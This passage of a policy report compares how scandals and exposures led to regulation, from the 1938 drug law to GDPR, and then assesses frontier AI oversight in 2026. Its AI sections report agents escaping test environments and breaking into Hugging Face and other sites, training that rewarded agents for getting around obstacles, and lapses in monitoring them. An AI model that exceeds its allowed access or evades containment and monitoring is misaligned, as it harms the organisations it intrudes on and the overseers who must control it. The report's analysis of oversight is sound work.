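- What else happened at the time? WorldCom's announcement came during a long fall in share prices and a few months before an election.
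- What changed in the text afterwards? A new clause that closely matches what the exposure revealed is strong evidence of influence. The duty to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS is an example.
- What happened where there was no exposure? Another country or industry can show what lawmakers might have done anyway, but close matches are rare.

### The 1938 drug law

The American drug law of 1938 is a good case for trying these questions because it followed a disaster rather than a leak. The FDA had sought a stronger law since 1933, with help from journalists and consumer groups, according to FDA's *Part II*. The bill was stuck in Congress in autumn 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) reports 105 deaths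 and notes that the law at the time did not require companies to test a drug for toxicity before selling it. In its first telegrams, Massengill asked for the product back without saying that it could kill, and it sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* credits the public outcry with ending five years of delay and reshaping the drug provisions, which now required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The deaths therefore affected both the timing and the text of the law, although officials were already worried about sulfanilamide. AIHP, a pharmacy history institute, reports that the FDA had investigated the drug in the summer before the deaths and drafted an outline for regulating it.

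Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) uses this law to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and pushes politicians to regulate. They noted that scholars constantly repeat this story but have seldom tested it, and that knowing a law followed a disaster doesn't show how the disaster led to it. Public anger may have forced politicians to act, or officials may have used the disaster to get powers they already wanted. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason magazine's review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, describes officials doing the latter repeatedly. Both explanations fit the 1938 law, because the FDA already had a bill but could not get it passed until people died.

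### The cases compared

The table counts months from the first major publication or testimony to the date the law passed.

| Exposure or disaster | Made public | Law passed | Months | Deaths or losses | Text already drafted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs emails | April 2010 | July 2010 | 3 | Part of the 2008 financial crisis | Yes, before the Senate |
| Cambridge Analytica (California) | March 2018 | June 2018 | 3 | Data from 87 million profiles | Yes, as a ballot measure |
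| *The Jungle* | February 1906 | June 1906 | 4 | No reliable count | Yes for food, no for meat |
| Connecticut towing | January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 | Drivers' cars | Yes, a narrower 2023 bill |
| Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 | About 105 deaths | Yes, from 1933 |
| Enron, then WorldCom | October 2001 | July 2002 | 9 | Two huge bankruptcies | Yes, proposals from 2000 |
| *Unsafe at Any Speed* | November 1965 | September 1966 | 10 | 49,000 road deaths in 1965 | No, only hearings |
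| Facebook Files (EU) | September 2021 | October 2022 | 13 | Disputed harm to teenagers | Yes, from 2020 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | March 2019 | December 2020 | 21 | 346 deaths | No |
| Facebook Files (UK) | September 2021 | October 2023 | 25 | Disputed harm to teenagers | Yes, from May 2021 |
| Wirecard | January 2019 | May 2021 | 28 | €1.9 billion missing | No |
| Snowden (EU) | June 2013 | April 2016 | 34 | Loss of privacy | Yes, from 2012 |
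| Vioxx | November 2004 | September 2007 | 34 | Tens of thousands of heart attacks | No |
| Tobacco papers | May 1994 | June 2009 | 181 | Hundreds of thousands of US deaths a year | No bill close to passing |
| Cambridge Analytica (Congress) | March 2018 | None | – | Data from 87 million profiles | No agreed text |
| Facebook Files (Congress) | September 2021 | None | – | Disputed harm to teenagers | No |
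| Theranos | October 2015 | None | – | Investors' $452 million, wrong test results | Yes, an FDA draft policy |
| Exxon | 2015 | None | – | Not measurable | No |

The number of deaths does little to explain how quickly the laws passed. Cigarettes killed far more people than anything else in the table, and the cigarette law took the longest. Connecticut changed its towing law in five months although nobody had died.

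Having a draft ready seems to matter more. The nine laws that lawmakers or officials had at least partly drafted beforehand took a median of eight months, compared with 28 for the other five. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and the starting date is debatable. Counting from WorldCom's announcement instead of the first Enron stories would cut the time for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from nine months to one. A draft also doesn't guarantee a law, since one existed in the Theranos case and was not enacted.

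### Two centuries of scandals and rules

A larger sample avoids some of these problems. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) covers financial scandals and financial rules in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. The researchers searched histories and each country's leading newspapers, then asked local experts to check the results. An accounting scandal had to involve financial reporting that people condemned as immoral or illegal, harm outsiders such as shareholders, and cause a public outcry. The researchers also included other corporate scandals, such as bribery and insider trading. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new rules.

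For each country and year, the study recorded whether there were any new scandals and whether there were any new rules. It then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a new rule, after allowing for earlier rules, national income and inflation. The chance of a new rule in a given year was 16% in a country with no recent scandals and 22% in a country with a scandal in each of the previous three years. The difference is real but modest, and it fits the impression that most scandals change no law.

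Scandals were also more likely after new rules, and this link was stronger than the one from scandals to later rules. The chance of a new scandal was 21% in a country with no recent rules and 35% in one that had passed a rule in each of the previous three years. The paper suggests that governments may fail to enforce the new rules, companies may move their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover, or badly designed rules may cause new problems.

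More encouragingly, a rise in scandals after a new law can mean that the law is working, because it has turned conduct people used to tolerate into a recognised offence. Before the United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, many companies treated bribes as a cost of doing business. The SEC brought eight cases in the ban's first ten years and more than 50 in its first twenty.

Hail and colleagues do not say why regulators react to scandals. The pattern would look the same whether regulators were trying to protect the public, putting on a show for it while serving the industry, or following an ideology. Scandals helped to predict rules in 14 of the 26 countries, and more clearly in emerging markets than in developed ones. For the years after 1970, the researchers found no significant link between scandals and rules in either direction. One reason may be that scandals had become too common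 to compare years with and without them. Britain had only six years without one between 1970 and 2015. Most of the cases in the table date from after 1970, so the study is weak evidence that exposure caused the law in those cases. It also covers only finance, and it dates each rule by its enactment, although officials may have drafted it years earlier.

### Public anger or quiet cooperation?

Culpepper and Lee assume in *Billionaire Backlash* that large companies usually win fights over regulation because the public isn't paying attention. But many voters are vaguely unhappy with big business, even if they don't express it. The political scientist V.O. Key called this kind of view latent opinion. Lee told Grossmann that a scandal turns this feeling into visible outrage, partly by reducing a complicated question to a simple one. Politicians can then stop opposing a policy without changing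 their minds about it if they decide that opposition has become too politically risky, as Senate Republicans apparently did after Carl Levin's Goldman Sachs hearing.

Culpepper and Lee think this works best on "hard" issues, which most people know they don't understand. It works badly on "easy" ones, where voters already know their party's position, as with Exxon and climate change. It also requires a persistent person with a remedy to offer. In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was collecting signatures to put a privacy law to a public vote when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. State legislators expected voters to approve his law, so they passed their own version, which would be easier to amend later. When technology companies tried to weaken that version, Mactaggart put a stricter measure on the 2020 ballot. Voters approved it, and legislators may strengthen but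 not weaken it.

Their best example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with personal data. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012. On 2 June 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering it through the European Parliament, complained that about 80% of the amendments came from outside the EU, mainly from Silicon Valley. Four days later newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American surveillance and technology companies' role in it. Prospect reports that Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, promoted the draft as Europe's answer. Parliament passed its version in March 2014 with only ten members voting against.

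The final law was also stricter than the Commission's proposal, with maximum fines of 4% of a company's worldwide turnover instead of 2%. The Parliament added a clause, which survived in altered form, restricting companies from handing over data just because a foreign court or authority demands it. That clause closely matches what Snowden revealed, so the leak probably strengthened the law as well as saving it. But the leak did not supply the law's main idea, and the GDPR does not cover national security agencies, whose spying had caused the outrage.

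The United States had the same leak but no bill under debate. The Obama administration consulted the technology companies closely before producing a privacy proposal, which neither they nor privacy campaigners liked. This contrast suggests that having a draft ready matters, but other differences may also explain it. The American government was responsible for much of the surveillance and had its own reasons to repair its relationship with the companies.

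*Media versus Special Interests* (Dyck, Moss and Zingales, 2013) also emphasises the public, but starts from the economics of news. An ordinary voter gains almost nothing by studying regulation, while a company gains a great deal by lobbying on it. Newspapers and magazines can partly offset the company's advantage by making news about regulation entertaining enough to sell. The paper found that muckraking magazines of the early twentieth century affected how members of Congress voted on regulatory issues. This supports the idea that Sinclair and other reporters influenced lawmakers, even where bills already existed.

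In *The Journalism of Outrage*, Protess, Cook and colleagues (1992) found that investigative reporters often work with officials to set the agenda for reform. They doubt that the usual account, in which a story angers the public and politicians respond to that anger, always holds. Some journalists told the researchers about stories in advance so that the team could survey the public and policymakers before and after publication. When NBC exposed fraud in home health care, for example, opinion shifted, but the researchers traced the policy changes to the journalists' work with Senate staff. If that is typical, an outsider who sees a hearing soon after a broadcast may overestimate the effect of public anger.

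This account fits Ralph Nader's case well, because he was advising Senator Ribicoff's subcommittee while he finished his book. Connecticut is a weaker fit, since publication itself seems to have led the state's motor vehicles commissioner to promise a review.

Allies can also join a campaign after publication. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2018) studied the Sunday Times's campaign for British children harmed before birth by the drug thalidomide. The newspaper published something every week from 1972 into 1973. Members of Parliament, the manufacturer's shareholders and consumers who boycotted the manufacturer's drinks added pressure. The families won much larger compensation. The Bureau concluded that an investigation needs sustained coverage and help from people outside the newsroom.

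### Can a scandal still unite people?

Culpepper and Lee's most convincing examples are at least ten years old, as Prospect objected, and news audiences have become more divided since then. Culpepper and Lee partly concede the point, writing that billionaires "can now sow immediate doubt" about scandals that once would have restrained them.

The best support for the view that exposure leads to regulation comes from an experiment. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, based on real news reports, while others read a neutral article about a retailer. The scandal article increased support for regulating technology companies in all four countries. The effect was largest in the United States, at about a third of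 a point on a five-point scale, although the researchers had expected none there. The effect did not differ significantly between left and right in any country. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, strong support for regulation rose from 36% to 50%.

The experiment only partly answers the objection. It shows that conservatives and progressives can draw similar conclusions from the same article, but in ordinary life they choose different articles to read, as they did with FTX. Culpepper and colleagues also expect scandals involving a politically active chief executive to be more divisive.

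Divided media have made agreement harder on some subjects, but recent legislation shows that it is still possible. Republican leaders co-sponsored the Boeing bill in 2020, and Connecticut's Senate passed the towing law by 33 votes to 3 in 2025. Even the Kids Online Safety Act, which later stalled over its wording, won 91 votes in the Senate.

### Conditions for transfer

Seven circumstances recur in the cases where an exposure led to formal oversight. They come from the same cases they are meant to explain, and those cases are too few to show the separate effect of each circumstance.

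1. Authenticated documents. These are well supported as a help. Boeing's records shaped the 2020 law, and the tobacco papers were hard to deny once the company had demanded them back. *The Jungle* lacked them, so Roosevelt sent investigators. But Exxon's papers were genuine and led to no federal law.

2. Identifiable victims. The support is weaker than campaigners tend to think. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected stories about particular victims to move opinion more than a plain account of what the company did, but in the experiments they mostly did not. The GDPR passed without such victims. Congress also tightened drug law in 1962 after thalidomide injured thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, although an FDA reviewer had kept the drug off the American market. Victims may still influence lawmakers who meet them, as Boeing's critics believed when relatives attended the hearings.

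3. A standard that was broken. The evidence is mixed. Accounting rules made it easy to show that WorldCom's entries were false. But Boeing's certification had followed the rules, and Congress responded by changing them. A clear breach can even reduce the pressure for a new law, because prosecutors can deal with it under the old one, as they did with Theranos.

4. An investigator with compulsory powers. This has good support where the company holds the evidence. The Boeing committee, Levin's subcommittee and Minnesota's lawyers all obtained records that reporters could not. Connecticut's reporters managed without such powers because towing companies already had to file forms with the state. In the Exxon case a House chairman had the power but used it against the company's accusers.

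5. A drafted remedy with a route to passage. This is the best-supported condition, and both parts matter. Congress had no agreed privacy text after Cambridge Analytica. The VALID Act on laboratory tests was ready but lost its place in a must-pass bill. *Building an Agenda for Regulatory Change* describes how a 2012 New York Times series on drugged racehorses gave an existing bill the problem it needed, yet Congress did not pass a national racing law until December 2020.

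6. A body able to enforce the law. Lawmakers can pass a law without one, as they did for car safety and auditing, where they created new bodies. An existing agency makes the drafting easier, as in 1906 and 2007. The condition matters more after enactment. The FDA has the power to fine companies that hide trial results, but it has not yet used it.

7. Opinion not yet fixed by party. Surveys and experiments give this moderate support, and the Exxon story lacked it in the United States. In Culpepper and Lee's experiments, reading about Exxon increased support for climate regulation in Britain, France and Germany, but among Americans it did so only for Democrats. Agreement between the parties is not enough by itself, however, as the Kids Online Safety Act has shown.

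## Frontier AI: what insiders have exposed and how they are protected

Since 2024, employees, reporters and hacked organisations have revealed a good deal about frontier AI developers. Three of the conditions for transfer concern such evidence: authenticated documents, identifiable victims and a broken standard. No exposure of a frontier developer has yet clearly met all three.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

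In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the promise covered even criticism based on public facts. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI quickly apologised and said it would remove them from future contracts.

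OpenAI could not deny the terms because they were in its own exit paperwork. The episode shows that a contract can backfire on a company, even though contracts usually cause less outrage than private detectives do. Threatening to take away pay people had already earned probably looked worse than an ordinary confidentiality clause.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* counts 11 signers from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half stayed anonymous. The signers warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and asked companies to adopt four principles. One was not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about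 risks after other channels have failed.

The letter was fairly general testimony and did not reveal a failed test or a hidden accident. Its most specific complaint was about the law. The signers said that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

The signers' lawyers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that OpenAI's agreements broke the agency's rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied. In October 2024 the company published its whistleblowing policy, which routes complaints through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against them. Other developers did not have to adopt the changes OpenAI had made to its own practices.

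### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were trying to complete a cybersecurity exercise. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers and wrote the article with two others, one of them a former DeepMind researcher.

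In August, OpenAI published a technical report describing warning signs that its staff had missed, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended.

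OpenAI published this dated account of missed warnings within weeks, while Minnesota's lawyers spent years extracting the same kind of record from the tobacco companies. But OpenAI decided what to include and when to publish, and outsiders kept finding more. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. Koch lists further intrusions that became public after July, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of American government agencies. OpenAI had kept at least one of them quiet for weeks before outside investigators found it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

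Other developers had similar accidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Sabin notes, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Google confirmed that month that its Gemini model had entered companies' systems, the Indian Express reported.

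When a company was the first to announce an incident, nobody exposed it in the strict sense. Such announcements are still useful evidence because a company can't easily dispute its own account, but they reveal much less about what executives knew beforehand.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, also said that OpenAI added no new security measures afterwards, but that claim rests on their word. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times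 story.

These emails are the closest thing in AI to the tobacco papers, because they predate the harm, describe a specific weakness, and show executives choosing to go ahead. But they most resemble Ed Pierson's warning to Boeing about exhausted factory workers, because they prove that someone raised the problem, not that better monitoring would have prevented the accident.

OpenAI later supplied some evidence on that question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when the company replayed the incident with new monitoring software, the software flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The test favored the software because the developers knew by then what to look for, but the result suggests that the two employees were right about what was missing.

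Constantin also describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter of 31 August had not mentioned the employees' warnings. The omission would be serious if the earlier letter had asked about such warnings, but it would still be weaker evidence than the tobacco executives' sworn testimony.

In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had warned senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Those staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology, which is a different danger from a model breaking out. The story followed OpenAI's disclosure that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.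 Having five sources strengthens the account, but recollections from unnamed people are easier to dismiss than emails.

### Jacob Coxon's forecast

The exposure that most alarmed Congress was a post on the social network X that contained no documents. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity when he quit. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Reuters noted that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from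 AI staff.

The tobacco papers and the Facebook Files were strong evidence because investigators could compare dated private records with the companies' public statements. Coxon offered a forecast, which nobody can authenticate, and his former colleagues did not deny it. The documents Merrell Williams smuggled out would have revealed much less if tobacco scientists had said publicly in 1963 that cigarettes were addictive.

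Others could check one claim in Coxon's post, that AI developers sincerely hold this belief. Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, confirmed it under their own names. That rules out the suspicion that Coxon invented or exaggerated his colleagues' fears, though the fears could still be mistaken. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

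On 5 October Coxon testified to New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as fellow witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent representatives, who could not put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). They may have been answering honestly, since nobody has a reliable method for estimating that risk, but their answer left council members with no company figure to compare with the witnesses' warnings.

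A forecast can be powerful evidence if an organisation wrote it down and then acted despite it. The FAA's crash estimate for the 737 MAX, for example, was damaging because the agency had let the planes keep flying. The equivalent for AI would be an internal estimate that a test was likely to go wrong, dated before executives approved it.

### Chatbots and bereaved families

Unlike Coxon's warning, lawsuits over chatbots have involved named victims. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and friends, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

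Both families could quote their sons' conversations with the chatbots, so they didn't need an insider or a subpoena to begin their lawsuits. In this respect they were better placed than the smokers who sued tobacco companies, and more like the Connecticut car owners who had their own receipts. They would still need discovery to prove what the companies had known.

State laws followed within about a year. New York put rules for AI companions into its budget, a must-pass bill, in May 2025. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, that October. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California's law also lets injured users sue and requires companies to report annually to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027.

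Garcia campaigned for the California bill, which a state senator introduced about three months after she sued. Her case probably helped produce it. This somewhat supports the idea that identifiable victims matter, which the older cases supported only weakly. But lawmakers were already worried about children online, and the laws cover a narrow kind of product. They mainly set rules of conduct, require no outside audit, and would not have applied to the break-ins.

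The table compares the evidence in each case.

| Exposure | Documents | Victims | Broken standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms | The agreements | Departing staff | Possibly SEC rules |
| Right to Warn letter | None | None named | None |
| Break-ins during tests | Companies' own reports | Hacked organisations | Unauthorised access, but no person planned it |
| Warnings about monitoring | Emails seen by reporters | The same organisations | No known legal duty |
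| Coxon's post | None | None yet | None |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Conversations | Named teenagers | Disputed in court |

The break-ins come closest to meeting all three conditions, but a hacked company is unlikely to move voters as much as a bereaved parent does. It's also unclear how laws written for human hackers apply when no employee chose the target.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently.

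OpenAI says it found "a significant breach of trust" and that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company praised the researchers' work and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it says the three mishandled.

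The researchers deny wrongdoing. In a letter published on 8 October, they said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. Each gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- Korbak said that managers told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job."
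- Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its "near-term interests".

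The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This detail could help either side, because people use disappearing messages to guard against hackers as well as to hide leaks, and the messages that might have settled the dispute are gone.

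Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly reviewed the evidence, so calling the dismissals retaliation would be premature. The company had good reason to guard its secrets, and some of its staff had complained that it guarded them too loosely. But the timing was bad. Koch notes that OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. In September, all three researchers had also written publicly about AI safety or the pace of development.

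The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. The researchers said former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

An earlier case shows how hard it is to judge such disputes from outside. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections.

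### Protection when no law has been broken

Many frontier AI developers are based in California, so California law matters most. LawAI explains that a long-standing section of the state's labour code protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. It doesn't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose tests show that a model can, with a little coaxing, give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release broke a law, the company could punish an employee for telling the authorities.

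California partly filled this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. It protects a warning about a danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's requirements. Transformer notes that SB 53 covers fewer kinds of workers than SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier.

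The Hugging Face breach shows how high this threshold is. An employee who had foreseen it would have expected stolen data and compromised servers at another company. That is a serious harm, but the employee would have found it hard to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Unless the testing broke some other rule, the employee would have taken a legal risk by reporting it.

Senator Charles Grassley, who had supported David Graham over Vioxx, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protection as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. On 20 August, when the amendment was still waiting for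 a vote, Sayidali and colleagues called it the proposal's best chance of becoming law.

The "substantial and specific" test has protected federal employees for decades, and LawAI notes that Illinois uses a similar test for all employees. "Substantial" excludes trivial complaints without requiring a catastrophe. "Specific" excludes general unease, so a prediction like Coxon's might not qualify, whereas an email about the lack of monitoring in a particular set of tests probably would. The test therefore favours evidence that investigators can use. Engineers also don't have to decide whether conduct is illegal in an industry with few rules. A bounty could not replace this protection, because it is a share of a penalty, and there is no penalty without a violation.

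Companies reasonably object that a very broad law could let a competitor obtain trade secrets by hiring an employee who then "disclosed" them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals. LawAI proposes to address these risks by giving staff a secure government office to report to. But the current federal exception for trade secrets has the same gap as California's labour code. Since 2016, it has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Unless Congress closes that gap too, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could keep their job under a new law but still be sued over the secrets in the report.

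Contracts are another obstacle. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but an employee can't count on that. Grassley's bill would bar agreements that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration, which usually keeps disputes out of public view.

It is unclear whether any of this would have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to officials, lawmakers or an employee's superiors, and METR is a private nonprofit. The researchers also deny disclosing anything they shouldn't have, which makes it awkward for them to claim protection for a disclosure. A law could solve this by giving outside evaluators a right to speak to staff and forbidding companies to punish staff who answer. The 2020 aviation law similarly forbids managers to interfere with the engineers who check Boeing's planes for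 the FAA.

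## Frontier AI: investigators, bills and regulators

Outside evaluators would need a statute to give them the right to question a developer's staff, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. The remaining conditions for the pattern in other industries to carry over to AI concern the institutions that could produce such a law. They are an investigator with the power to compel evidence, a drafted remedy with a route to passage, a body able to enforce it, and opinion that has not yet settled along party lines.

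### Letters and subpoenas

On 10 August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent three letters on behalf of House Democrats. One asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The other two put 23 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could do so.

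OpenAI's reply left out its employees' warnings about monitoring. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked 11 more sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin, they also asked OpenAI to continue a pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI could refuse all of this without penalty, whereas the committee that wrote to Boeing could have followed its letters with a subpoena.

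The New York City Council had more success because it could threaten to subpoena companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the council's 5 October hearing after the office of its speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it might subpoena them. Meta had already agreed. The council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit, which had not answered its requests. Members were considering bills to pay whistleblowers a share of penalties, let injured people sue developers, and require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone used them in the city. A city can't regulate how a company in California trains a model, but it can question the company's representatives on the record.

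The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has broader powers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, opened that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

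The FTC can therefore get internal records that Casar could only ask for. But it usually investigates in private, and its general authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, not dangerous ones as such. It would have a stronger case against a company that misled customers about its safeguards than against one that ran a reckless test but was honest about it. The inquiry could also end as the Cambridge Analytica case did, with a penalty for only one company.

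### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control, with subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. "AI companies and policy" is one of its ten headings; others include data centres, surveillance by immigration agencies, and Elon Musk's companies.

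The best-developed plans concern Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Members of both parties want to know whether its chips reached China in violation of export controls, and what role government officials played in the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. These are serious questions, but answering them will not show whether any developer's safety claims are true.

Plans for an inquiry into AI safety are less advanced. Casar's August letter set out a reasonable agenda: what caused the break-ins, whether the companies were negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Such a committee could settle which lawmakers are responsible for AI. Committees currently share that responsibility.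 For example, the House sent one AI safety bill to both its commerce and science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which makes her a likely chair. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles she wants legislation to follow. She also helped write the 2020 aircraft law, so she has seen how a committee can use a company's records.

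Investigating Nvidia could draw Congress away from AI safety, since Congress has limited time for large investigations and the Nvidia one involves a possible scandal in the administration. But the main Nvidia hearings so far have been in the intelligence, foreign affairs and banking committees, so the commerce committees are free to examine the AI developers.

### Who would check the developers?

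Lawmakers have drafted several AI bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan revised in November. Two more bills followed within weeks.

The proposals differ most on who would verify what developers say and on preemption, the displacement of state laws.

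| Proposal | Who would check developers | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
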